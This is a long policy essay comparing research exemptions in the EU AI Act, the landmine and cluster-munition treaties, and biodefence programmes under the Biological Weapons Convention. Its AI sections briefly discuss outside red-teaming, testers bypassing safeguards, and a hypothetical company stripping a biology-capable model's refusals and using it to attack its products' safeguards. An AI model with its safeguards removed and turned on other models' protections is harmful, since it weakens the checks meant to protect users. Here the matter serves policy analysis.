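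Outside testers work on models that belong to someone else, and companies' terms of service often forbid users to get round safeguards. A tester who does so for a good reason can lose the account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith, provided they report flaws responsibly.

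Researchers also asked for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from that ban. This was a reasonable reading of the statute, but it left testers dependent on the platforms. Longpre and a larger group repeated the call for safe harbours in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Such a promise from a company would protect testers from the company itself, whereas the British defence protects them from prosecution.

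### A biology model that nobody sells

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, finds that it is unusually good at biology, and decides not to sell it. About forty employees use the model for two years, and internal documents always call this use "evaluation".

In the first six months they evaluate the model itself by measuring how much it helps with laboratory problems, removing its refusals and measuring again. In the EU, Article 2(8) exempts all of this work, and Article 3(63) keeps the model outside the definition of a general-purpose model, so the duties to document the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents do not start. Article 2(8) applies however dangerous the model proves to be, and a bad result would give the company a reason to continue testing.

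The staff then find that the model is good at testing other models. They use it to attack the safeguards on the company's commercial products and to grade those products' answers to biology questions. They still call this evaluation, but they are now using the model as a tool. On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) no longer applies once the company has connected the model to its testing software and supplied the resulting system to staff in the Union. Article 2(6) does not exempt the company either, because it built a general-purpose model and is using it to improve products. The model would count as placed on the market. If it has systemic risk, the company would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

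The company would probably disagree and argue that it has not placed the model on any market, that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development, and that a recital cannot change this. If it is right, the duties on general-purpose models never take effect. The rules on systems might still apply, but most of their demanding requirements concern listed high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the list does not include testing other models.

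Whether the Act applies also depends on location. If the staff, the servers and the results all stay in California, the Act probably does not apply on anyone's reading. If a team in Dublin uses the system, the company is using it in the Union. Pistillo argues that the Act can still apply if the team receives only the results, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union.

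The exemption would no longer apply if the company later sold the model. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so a company that expects to sell has a reason to keep good records from the start. Companies that never sell don't have this reason, even though their models may be more dangerous.

The British Act does not affect this model because its offences concern sexual imagery. The company can therefore keep a model that helps with pathogens without authorisation, while a charity that wants to hold an abuse-image generator will need a minister's permission. New York's academic exclusion does not cover companies, but the state's Act imposes no duties until January 2027. California's SB 53 addresses this case most clearly, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic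 risk from internal use of their models.

If the company later gave the model to a defence contractor for exclusively military work in the EU, Article 2(3) would exclude that system from the AI Act entirely. Otherwise, whether the Act exempts the model depends on what the forty people were doing with it each day. The usage logs would show whether they were testing the model or using it for other work, but under the company's interpretation of the Act, it doesn't even have to tell a regulator that the model exists.

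## What happened to the landmines kept for training?

States that keep landmines for training have had to report them since the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (the Mine Ban Treaty) came into force in 1999, whereas a company that relies on the EU's research exemption for an AI model does not have to tell anyone what it keeps. The states' reports have many gaps, but they give more than twenty years of figures on an exemption that nearly everyone agrees has a good purpose.

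States have got rid of most of the mines they first set aside for training. A few countries hold most of the rest, and some of them have hardly used theirs. Finland, which has the largest stock, has since left the treaty.

### What states may keep and what they must report

Article 3 limits the mines a state keeps for demining research and training to the "minimum number absolutely necessary", and each state works out that number for itself. A single limit for every member would have been hard to choose because their needs differ so much. Ireland keeps 41 mines, while institutions in Sri Lanka used 2,304 in 2024. But without a set limit, outsiders need to know what a state does with its mines before they can dispute its minimum. States can set a limit voluntarily. Canada's defence department has a ceiling of 2,000 mines and holds 1,475.

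Each state's annual Article 7 report, due by 30 April, must list the types and quantities of retained mines, their lot numbers where possible, and the institutions allowed to hold them. States don't have to report how many mines they used during the year or expect to use in the next. A state can therefore comply fully with Article 7 by reporting the same number every year.

The members tried to fix this at a 2019 review conference, where they agreed to also report how they use and destroy retained mines, and to destroy any surplus they find in their annual reviews. These were political commitments that did not change the treaty text. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website still describes information on use as voluntary, and counts 54 states that have provided at least some.

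The treaty has no routine inspections. Members can ask another state to clarify a doubt, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission, but the number of mines a state declares is normally its own count.

### From a million mines to about a hundred thousand

Eighty-eight states originally kept a total of 1,177,703 mines under the exemption, according to *Mines Retained*, a June 2021 fact sheet from Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By 2021 states had destroyed 88% of those mines, leaving 143,160.

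The exemption's limit probably helped bring about this reduction, and the first declarations were probably far too high. If the original million mines had really been the minimum needed for training, states could not have given up seven-eighths of them and carried on training deminers. Still, states gave them up without inspectors and mostly without deadlines, which is a better result than a sceptic about self-reporting would have predicted.

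The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), the latest official count, lists 58 states that keep mines. Its companion document, the Convention's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), gives their stocks by year. The most recent figures for all 58 states add up to about 113,000 mines. Stocks have fallen since 2021, and Sri Lanka accounts for roughly half of the drop.

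Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 62 holders, while the official list has 58. Twenty-three states held more than 1,000 mines each, down from 31 in 2021, and two of them, Bangladesh and Finland, held more than 12,000 each. Definitions may explain some of the difference between the counts, since the official list dropped Cambodia after the country stated that the mines it keeps are not anti-personnel mines as the treaty defines them. Nigeria's absence from the December 2025 list is harder to explain, because the treaty's website lists it as a holder and Landmine Monitor had recorded 3,364 mines there in 2021.

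Even the total of 113,000 is uncertain, because twelve of the 58 states last gave a figure in 2014 or earlier. Togo's figure of 436 dates from 2004, and Venezuela's 4,874 from 2012. These twelve states account for about 16,000 mines, or one in seven of the total. An outsider cannot tell whether those mines are still in storage, used up or lost.

Only 79 of the 163 states that owed a report in 2025 had sent one by the time of the progress report. States with retained mines did better, with 36 of 58 reporting, compared with 43 of the other 105. That is mildly encouraging, since theirs are the reports that matter here. But the 22 states with retained mines that had not reported hold about a quarter of the declared mines.

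The members also score themselves on their promises about retained mines. In 2025, 20 of the 58 holders (34%) reported a smaller stock. Nineteen (33%), including twelve of those 20, met a second indicator, which appears to count states that explained how they use or plan to use their mines. Iraq and Japan reported using or trying to use alternatives to live mines. The official table lists this last result as 0.03%, but two out of 58 is about 3%.

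These scores are less informative than they look. A state that destroys a single mine gets the same credit as one that destroys half its stock. Bangladesh is one of the 19 because it gave an explanation, even though it used no mines. Bulgaria is one of the 20 with a smaller stock, but the table in the same document shows its stock rising from 3,304 to 3,416.

### How long would the stocks last?

A better test of need is to compare the size of a stock with how fast it shrinks. The table below does this for eight states, using the yearly figures from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention.

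| State | Earlier stock | Stock in 2025 | Average fall per year | Years the rest would last at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 21,153 (2019) | 6,121 | 2,505 | 2 |
| Japan | 898 (2019) | 547 | 59 | 9 |
| Croatia | 4,973 (2019) | 3,564 | 235 | 15 |
| Ireland | 55 (2019) | 41 | 2 | 18 |
| Sweden | 6,009 (2019) | 5,041 | 161 | 31 |
| Finland | 16,192 (2018) | 15,509 | 98 | 159 |
| Greece | 5,599 (2019) | 5,497 | 17 | 323 |
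| Bangladesh | 12,050 (2021) | 12,050 | 0 | No end |

This measure is crude because some states also destroy mines that are old or surplus. The stock then falls by more than the number used, which makes it look more necessary than it is. The measure can also make a stock look less necessary than it is, because some work does not use a mine up. A dog can learn the smell of the same mine many times, and a technician can calibrate a detector on it. A state may also need examples of many different types. Greece, for instance, keeps its mines to train soldiers and dogs, so 17 a year could be an accurate count of the mines it destroys in training.

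Still, a stock that would last 150 years is hard to justify as the minimum absolutely necessary, especially when the state does not report what it does with the mines. The size of the stock alone would not have revealed the problem, since Sri Lanka held more mines than Finland in 2019 but then ran its stock down quickly. Testing does not use up copies of an AI model, so the same comparison would not work for them, and need would have to be judged by reported use.

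### Sri Lanka and Bangladesh

Sri Lanka first declared its retained mines in 2018. By June 2021, Landmine Monitor listed it as the largest holder and as one of seven states that had never reported using any. The other six were Djibouti, Togo, Nigeria, Cape Verde, Oman and Burundi. This record reflects worse on Togo, which had declared its mines in 2003, than on Sri Lanka, which had only had three years to use them.

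The stock then fell in every year for which Sri Lanka reported a figure, to 14,489 in 2022, 9,825 in 2023 and 6,121 in 2025. The country's army, navy and air force use the mines to train dogs, test demining machines and study what a blast does to equipment. The figure for 2021 was already down to 16,718, so the fall had probably begun before the fact sheet came out. The timing therefore doesn't strongly suggest that Sri Lanka was responding to public criticism. Earlier questions may have played a part, or the armed forces may simply have started a testing programme.

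The latest figures also don't quite add up. Sri Lanka reported using 2,304 mines during 2024, but its stock fell by only 1,218 between its 2024 and 2025 reports. It may have added mines that deminers had recently dug up, or the two figures may cover different periods. Either explanation would be harmless. Readers can spot this kind of discrepancy only when a state reports both its use and its stock, as Sri Lanka did, rather than a single number each year.

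Bangladesh listed 12,050 mines in each of its last five reports. Landmine Monitor gave the same number in 2021, and the official progress report records that Bangladesh used none in 2024. Bangladesh says this is the minimum it needs to train its armed forces in mine action, but adds in the same entry that a board is disposing of mines and that the total will fall soon.

It is difficult to believe both parts of this explanation, because if 12,050 mines is the minimum, Bangladesh should not be able to dispose of any without harming its training. There is no sign that Bangladesh has laid these mines or plans to, so the most likely reason it still keeps them is that nobody in the army has had much reason to reconsider how many it needs. The treaty doesn't give them one, since Bangladesh reports its number on time and no one has the authority to tell it that the number is wrong.

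By contrast, France destroyed more than 2,000 of its retained mines between 2017 and 2023 because some had become unsafe to store and it rarely used certain types. An annual review is supposed to lead to reductions like this, since a state that checks how often it uses each type of mine will usually find some it can do without.

### Which uses need a live mine?

The case for keeping live mines is strongest when they are needed to test equipment. Canada uses them to test whether suits, boots and shields protect the people who clear mines, and its industry has no other source of live mines. Ireland uses them to develop procedures for making mines safe and to check whether detectors can find mines that contain very little metal. Croatia tests demining machines on them. Plastic copies would be little use for this work, and mistakes in it could lead to a deminer losing a leg.

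Training detection dogs is another good reason to keep mines. Bosnia and Herzegovina points out that its dogs must smell real explosive in training if they are to find mines in the field. It also requires demining organisations that no longer need their mines to hand them over for destruction.

The case for using live mines is weaker when the purpose is to teach soldiers what a mine looks like and how to approach one. Croatia's armed forces now train only with inert mines and keep the live ones for testing machines. Iraq has agreed to replace live devices with inert models in its courses, and Japan has replaced some of its live mines with simulated ones. None of these countries has reported that its deminers are worse trained as a result, though they might not disclose it if they were.

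Some declared uses do not obviously fit Article 3. Belgium uses mines to teach soldiers about the risk of mines, and Canada uses some to demonstrate their effects. On a generous reading, both could count as part of training people to clear mines. Besides detection and disposal, Zambia lists familiarising staff college students with the layout and density of minefields and preparing combat engineers "in mine warfare". Someone clearing a minefield needs to know how an army would lay one, so Zambia may well be within the rules, but the same lesson would also help someone lay a minefield. Denmark, by contrast, states that it does not use its mines to practise mine-laying.

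Asking states to describe how they use the mines is useful because their entries are public. Zambia wrote down what it does, so other members can disagree with it about what the article covers. Finland left its entry for the same question blank.

The number of mines a state keeps can overstate the danger. Germany's 81 items are directional mines that a soldier has to set off by command, and Germany maintains that they fall outside the treaty's definition. Serbia has removed and destroyed the fuses of 1,034 of its 3,134 mines, and Tanzania has deactivated 830 of its 1,780. Dogs and recruits can still train with a mine that has no fuse, but it is much less useful to an army. States that only need mines for that kind of training could do the same, and the number they kept would then matter much less.

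### Small stocks and states that kept none

Defenders of the exemption can also point out that training mines are a small part of the landmine problem, and that stockpiles overdue for destruction are a more pressing concern for anyone worried about mines being laid. The 113,000 mines that treaty members keep for training equal about 0.2% of the more than 55 million stockpiled mines they have destroyed. Greece and Ukraine together still hold about 3.6 million mines that they were due to destroy years ago. Greece keeps 5,497 mines for training, but it still has 261,347 that it was supposed to destroy by March 2008.

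The point about scale is fair, but the experience of states that gave up all their training mines is better evidence of whether the states with large stocks need them. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lists eight states that once kept mines and no longer do, with dates from 2008 for El Salvador to 2019 for Botswana, Brazil and Chile. Australia gave up its stock in 2016, and Angola disposed of its last 511 mines in 2024.

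Angola is the most interesting of these because it is still one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, so one would expect it to need a training stock if any state did. It had 965 mined areas left to clear, and its deminers destroyed more than 5,600 anti-personnel mines in 2024. Colombia, which also still has minefields, has kept no mines since 2013.

Deminers in countries with minefields may be able to learn from the live mines they meet at work every week. Senegal, for example, built up its stock of 50 from mines that deminers had collected or rebels had held. Ireland and Canada have no minefields, so they may need a stored supply more than Angola does. That would justify a few dozen mines in Ireland, but it does not explain the 12,050 in Bangladesh or why states with similar needs keep such different numbers.

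Peru is one of the few countries to have set an end date for keeping its training mines. It cut its stock from 2,015 mines in 2019 to 482 in 2024 and reported that it would destroy the rest by 2025. Its 2025 report still listed 482 mines, but that report covers 2024, so Peru may have kept to its plan.

### Finland leaves with its stock

Finland's stock of retained mines fell every time it reported, from 16,192 in 2018 to 15,509 in 2025, so it counted as one of the twenty states making progress under the official scoring. Finland also held the largest stock of any state in the treaty and did not state in the official table what the mines were for.

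Finland's withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 10 January 2026, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also left. These are the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and all five governments cited the threat from Russia. The treaty has 162 members after the five left and new members such as Lebanon joined, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, a summary by the British demining charity MAG.

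The treaty lets a state leave after six months' notice if it explains why and is not at war when the six months end. The state does not have to destroy its retained mines first. Once Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January, it no longer had to keep its mines for training only, limit their number or report on them. Its next report would have been due on 30 April. It is unclear whether the 15,509 mines are still kept for training, have gone to the army for use in war, or no longer exist.

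Finland may not have planned this. It had held the mines for years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its stock kept falling slowly afterwards. It also declared the mines to the United Nations every spring, which a government that wanted a secret reserve would be unlikely to do. The mines would make only a small reserve anyway, at about twelve per kilometre of Finland's 1,340-kilometre border with Russia.

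The stock could preserve knowledge of how to use mines. An army with thousands of working mines and engineers who handle them regularly can start using mines again sooner than one that has to learn from scratch. But this advantage should not be exaggerated. None of the other four states that left the treaty was on the December 2025 list of holders, and having no declared training stock did not stop them from leaving. In February 2026, Counter-IED Report published news that Poland, one of the four, was preparing to lay mines.

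A rule that made departing states destroy their training mines would therefore have achieved little, since a state that is free to lay mines can buy or make more. The more useful lesson from Finland is that while a state belongs to a treaty, other members have little reason to object to an unnecessarily large stock, because it looks like a minor administrative lapse. The excess matters only if the state leaves, and by then nobody can ask it to reduce the stock.

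### A stricter rule for cluster munitions

The countries that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 had seen the landmine exemption in use for nearly a decade. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions, some of which fail to go off and then behave much like mines. Like the landmine treaty, the convention lets states keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" for detection, clearance and destruction work, and neither treaty gives a figure.

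The main difference is in the reporting. For every year it holds cluster munitions, a state must submit a detailed report on their "planned and actual use" and their type, quantity and lot numbers. If it passes any to another member for training, it must name the recipient. States with cluster munitions therefore have a legal duty to do what landmine states promised each other in 2019. Under this rule, Bangladesh would have had to report each year that it had used no mines and how many it had planned to use.

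The newer exemption is looser in other respects. It covers developing countermeasures against cluster munitions, a broader purpose than any in the landmine treaty, and it lets states acquire munitions for these purposes as well as keep old ones. A state could justify quite an ambitious weapons-testing programme as work on countermeasures.

Only a small minority of the members keep any cluster munitions for training. The reporting rule doesn't fully explain this, because many members never had cluster munitions, and armies may have less use for them in training than for mines. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee punctual reports. Reports due on 30 April were still arriving when officials drafted a progress paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

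Asking countries how they plan to use their retained landmines is a clear improvement, because others can compare the plans with the next year's figures. Ecuador already reports its plans voluntarily. It destroyed 30 mines in two basic demining courses during 2024, expects to use 30 a year, and has 30 left. If it asks for more, the other treaty members will know what happened to the last ones.

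## How far did biological defence programmes stretch "protective purposes"?

Governments that keep landmines for training have to report how many they hold. Other countries would learn much less from a reported quantity of a biological agent, because a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. The treaty against biological weapons therefore sets no limit in grams or litres, and lets a state keep a dangerous agent if it has a protective or otherwise peaceful reason. Governments have given that reason for vaccine research that nobody disputes, and the Soviet Union used it to hide a vast weapons programme. The hardest cases are those in which a government probably does mean to defend itself, but builds part of a weapon to find out what threat it faces.

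### What Article I forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Article I's agents clause bans states from making, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities" that lack a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification, where "prophylactic" means disease-preventing. The article's weapons clause bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

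The agents clause has no list of banned germs, so it covers even agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. Legality depends on purpose, and the same culture of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Type and quantity are evidence of purpose, since a few grams might be enough to test a vaccine but several tonnes would be hard to explain. But *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) points out that judging a defence programme largely means judging intent, and that people judge intent partly by whom they already regard as an enemy.

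Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, traces how American officials decided which research was allowed. A 1969 memorandum from Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. A 1975 memorandum added studies of vulnerability. Neither expressly authorised anyone to create new pathogens or practise turning them into weapons. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the US Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited work to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. Within ten years of his testimony, other American agencies were testing how to spread germs.

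American criminal law is also looser than the treaty. Enemark notes that the 1990 statute criminalising biological weapons exempted delivery systems held for a protective purpose, although the treaty's weapons clause has no such exception. In 2001 Congress added "bona fide research" to the acceptable purposes. This may change few cases, since most honest research would count as peaceful anyway, but it lets a defendant cite research as a justification in its own right.

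### The toxin the CIA kept

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept shellfish toxin for covert operations, and the Army stored some of the toxin for it. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, moved about 11 grams, enough to kill thousands of people, into an agency laboratory in Washington instead of having it destroyed. It stayed there until the agency found it in 1975. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church held public hearings on it that September.

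Gordon testified that the toxin was rare, expensive to make and potentially useful to researchers. He also testified that he had understood Nixon's order to apply to the Defense Department. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of the toxin, but he had not put the instruction in writing.

The research justification had some basis, since scientists used this toxin to study nerves and the government later gave some of the supply to researchers. But the CIA had no research programme that needed it, and it sat in storage for five years. Gordon seems to have kept it because it was valuable and might be useful one day. An inventory by someone outside his branch would probably have revealed the stockpile within a year.

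### Programmes behind civilian fronts

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in 1973, shortly after signing the treaty. Enemark describes how it developed new biological weapons with military funding, while appearing to outsiders to be a state pharmaceutical enterprise that developed vaccines. Vaccine production was good cover because it can require growing a pathogen in bulk, with equipment that a weapons plant could also use. The Soviet leadership made the decision to run this programme, so no internal reviewer could have stopped it.

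Outsiders' best clue to the Soviet programme came from an accident in 1979. Anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed roughly a hundred civilians, according to *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors described the programme from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

No reading of "protective" could cover this violation. However, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. Enemark sees this as a possible reason the Soviet programme continued. A defector has some reason to make his old employer's motives look understandable, but if Alibek was right, even genuine disarmament did little good when the other side could not check it.

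South Africa had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention when it began Project Coast in 1981. The military justified the project as protection for troops in Angola, who might face chemical weapons supplied by the Soviet Union. Some of the work, such as making protective clothing, fitted that description. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the project through front companies. At one of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, staff put poisons and pathogens into chocolates, cigarettes and drinks to kill the government's opponents.

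The defence minister had approved Project Coast, and a committee of senior officers supervised it throughout, but the committee depended on Basson to tell it what he was doing. In 1998, after the government had closed the project, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the military command had been grossly negligent, because it paid for work that it did not understand and made no effort to understand. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002, but the country's medical council found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013.

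### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. Nearly everything known about them comes from the newspaper's reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, and from the book they published soon afterwards.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to study how other countries might deliver biological agents. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, built copies of a small Soviet-designed bomb, filled them with harmless substitutes for a pathogen and tested how they fell and spread their contents. Officials argued that such bombs were for sale on the international market, and pointed out that the copies lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon.

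People inside the government questioned the bomblet's legality three times between mid-1999 and early 2001, according to Rosenberg, and the work went ahead after CIA lawyers approved it. Officials briefed the White House and the intelligence committees of Congress, but reportedly nobody told President Bill Clinton. There was also a plan to create new strains of pathogens, but the agency reportedly halted it before anyone had altered a pathogen. Zanders and colleagues say the project failed one of the CIA's own conditions, which required credible intelligence that an adversary was developing the weapon. The CIA let the project end in early 2001 by not asking for more money.

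Bacchus was a project of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department. In 1999 and 2000 its team bought ordinary commercial equipment in the United States and Europe and built a small production plant at a former nuclear test site in Nevada. The team wanted to know whether the purchases would form a pattern that could reveal a terrorist, and found none. The plant cost $1.6 million and produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax. Lawyers approved the project because its purpose was defensive and nobody intended to make a real biological weapon.

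The purchases alone showed that a buyer could go unnoticed. The government ran the plant to show that the equipment also worked. This made the warning more convincing, but it also left the government with a plant that could have produced a weapon with different bacteria.

Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency programme to assess biological threats. Its most disputed part was a plan to recreate an anthrax strain that could defeat Russia's standard vaccine, which Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The agency planned to make a gram or less to learn whether the vaccine given to American troops would work against it. According to some later accounts, the strain had already been made by 2001, but Zanders and colleagues report that the Pentagon approved the work only in October, a month after the newspaper disclosed it.

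That winter, while investigators were looking for the source of the anthrax letters that had killed five Americans in late 2001, the Army confirmed that its scientists in Utah had been making small batches of powdered anthrax since the early 1990s to test detectors and decontamination. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, had sent the letters. If the FBI was right, the attacker had access to the bacteria through his work on defences against them.

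### Is a bomb without a fuse a weapon?

The Bush administration considered all this work lawful. It read the convention as allowing research on both pathogens and delivery systems if the purpose is protective. The bomblet was incomplete and nobody planned to use it, the Nevada plant had produced nothing harmful, and the anthrax strain was a published threat that might put soldiers at risk.

The wording supports this side more than critics usually admit. The weapons clause bans equipment designed to use "such" agents "for hostile purposes", and "such" seems to mean agents that have no peaceful justification. A lawyer could argue that a copy built for a wind tunnel has no hostile purpose and was never meant to hold such an agent.

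Enemark replies that the important word is "designed", which describes the object, not its owner's plans. A rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. The negotiators put an exception for protective purposes in the agents clause but not in the weapons clause. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, has explained that this was deliberate. Otherwise any state could have built every component of a weapon and called it defence. Rosenberg adds a practical reason for the difference. Doctors and vaccine makers need pathogens, but hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs a germ bomb, and a government that owns one may be tempted to use it in a desperate war.

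The critics have the better case on Clear Vision. The test was useful only if the copies behaved like the Soviet weapon, so Battelle had to reproduce the features that made it a weapon. The copies were less dangerous because they had no fuse and nobody could have used them as they were, but an arsenal could supply one.

Their case is weaker for the other two projects. Bacchus's legality depends on whether general-purpose fermenters become weapons equipment when arranged to imitate a weapons plant, and Enemark calls it questionable at best. He finds Jefferson the closest to permissible, because it would have used a tiny amount of a known strain to test a vaccine that soldiers were already receiving. But the US government would hardly have accepted that explanation if Iran had announced the same experiment.

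No authority has settled the argument. A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the United States has a veto there. American officials had disagreed among themselves, and some held that a bomb's purpose made no difference.

### Does defence require studying attack?

Threat-assessment research means making or testing a weapon, or part of one, to learn what defenders may face. The argument for it goes back to at least 1942, when a committee of American scientists concluded that preparing a defence requires knowledge of the offence, and that careful investigation has to supply this knowledge when experience can't. For example, a government needs to find out before an attack whether its vaccine works.

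In *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, Okutani (2007) tested this argument against the American record. During the Second World War, American and British planners knew little about enemy programmes, so they assumed that Germany had already done whatever their own countries could do. Germany had no such weapons programme, and Japan was spreading plague with infected fleas, which the planners had not expected. The Americans went on to build their own weapons, and by 1969 they had an arsenal but few usable vaccines or treatments. The one successful vaccine of the war years, against the cattle disease rinderpest, came from a project that began with defence and turned to the virus's potential as a weapon only afterwards.

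For about twenty years after 1969, the Army's medical programme did its work without large-scale threat assessment. The programme was unclassified and banned any attempt to make a pathogen more virulent. It spent roughly $23 million a year in 2006 dollars. Foreign scientists worked in its laboratories, and it developed a vaccine with Argentine researchers against a haemorrhagic fever found in Argentina. Okutani doubts that foreign governments would have allowed such vaccine trials if the research had been secret.

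This is good evidence that a defence programme can achieve a lot without building weapons. It doesn't show that the programme would have coped with a Soviet attack, because during the same years Biopreparat was genetically engineering agents that the Americans had not studied. Okutani concedes that we can't tell from the public record which side's science was ahead.

The choice of what to study is also a problem. Enemark cites the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker's warning against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way one's own scientists would. There are endless ways to alter a pathogen, and a laboratory that builds defences against imagined ones may end up racing against itself. Each new agent is also something that could escape or that a thief could steal. This argument is much weaker when there is solid intelligence about a particular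 weapon, as the CIA's own condition recognised. (Work that makes pathogens more dangerous has since acquired its own rules, under the name of gain-of-function policy.)

### The American threat-assessment centre

After 2001 the United States made this research permanent. The Department of Homeland Security created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former home of the American weapons programme. In a 2004 presentation its deputy director, George Korch, summed up the tasks of threat assessment as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same seven words would describe an offensive programme. In a report a year later, the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme and cited Chinese military studies of airborne bacteria, although NBACC also planned to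 study aerosols.

The centre's work was more modest than the presentation suggested. Its first risk assessment, which went to the White House in January 2006, ranked 28 human pathogens by the harm they could do and the likelihood that terrorists would use them. Only one was an enhanced strain. The centre commissioned research to fill gaps in knowledge that the ranking showed, with 35 to 50 projects running each year. The department had intended to classify everything, but by 2007 most projects were unclassified and most of the money went on well-known agents.

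Classified findings could still be useful. In one case researchers found a weakness in the water supply, and the department got the relevant standard changed without publicly saying why. Okutani was more worried about the step from ranking to research. Outsiders could not see how the centre chose which enhanced agents to investigate, and that choice determines whether a programme studies actual threats or invents them.

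Every project also had to pass a treaty review. The project's leader answered 22 questions, including whether the work would make an agent more harmful, help it resist treatment or involve a device for spreading it. A compliance office then sorted projects into three categories. Projects in the lowest category raised no concern and needed only a short summary. The highest category was for projects that involved recognised "experiments of concern", or whose quantities or equipment might make others doubt their purpose. A review group of senior officials, chaired by the department's deputy secretary, had to approve each of these, generally before any work began. A significant change to a project required a new review.

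This is a far better procedure than the one Clear Vision went through. The group catches drift because it reviews a project again when the work changes, and it considers how the project will look to foreigners as well as whether it is legal. But by July 2007 the group had met only four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so it probably spent little time on most of them.

The reviewers also had ties to the work. Battelle, which had built the Clear Vision bomblets, produced the risk assessment that guided the centre's research and won the contract to run the centre. In 2007 it created the scientific council that reviewed the centre's projects. The council's members were not publicly named and had no authority to recommend changes. An independent committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the risk assessment's method but not its findings.

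### How other countries review their programmes

Officials from five countries compared their reviews at a meeting in Washington in February 2008. The table below summarises the arrangements at that time, as described in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009).

| Programme | Main check on compliance | Must a project wait for compliance approval? | People from outside government |
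|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, defence | Committee from several ministries meets once a year | No | One senior academic |
| Canada, defence | Yearly audit of all projects, including secret ones | No | Three independent experts, who publish a report |
| Germany, armed forces | No formal treaty review; budget and scientific reviews; state inspections | No formal treaty approval | Civilian and foreign scientists review proposals |
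| United Kingdom, defence | Scientists ask for legal or policy advice when they see a need | No | None |
| United States, Defense Department | Each part of the department certifies itself and reports yearly | No | None |
| United States, Homeland Security | Formal review of every project | Yes, with rare exceptions | None in the review group |

The British arrangement depended most on individual judgement, because a scientist who saw no problem had no reason to ask for advice. Germany had the least formal treaty review but arguably gave outsiders the most information. Its armed forces did no secret biodefence research, published the topic and aims of every medical project, and had only 15 to 20 projects in a typical year. A country with a large secret programme could not copy this without giving up the secrecy. It could instead use experts like Canada's, who held security clearances and received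 briefings on classified work. They could also visit laboratories and speak to staff in private, powers that would have helped Project Coast's committee.

Most participants in Washington accepted that a government should have to justify its biodefence work, rather than have it presumed lawful until someone proves otherwise. They disagreed about how strong the justification must be. One proposal would have required a project to be both useful and critical to defence, but many thought "critical" was too strict and nearly impossible to measure. Some considered the idea relevant to work on weaponisation, where doubts about purpose are greatest.

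Another proposal would have treated creating a new pathogen for threat assessment as a breach unless credible evidence showed that someone else had already made it. Jefferson would have passed this test because the Russian strain had been described in a journal. The new strains considered under Clear Vision would probably have failed. Critics objected that civilian health agencies also create new pathogens for peaceful reasons, and that the rule ignored quantity, even though making ten kilograms has very different implications from making a gram.

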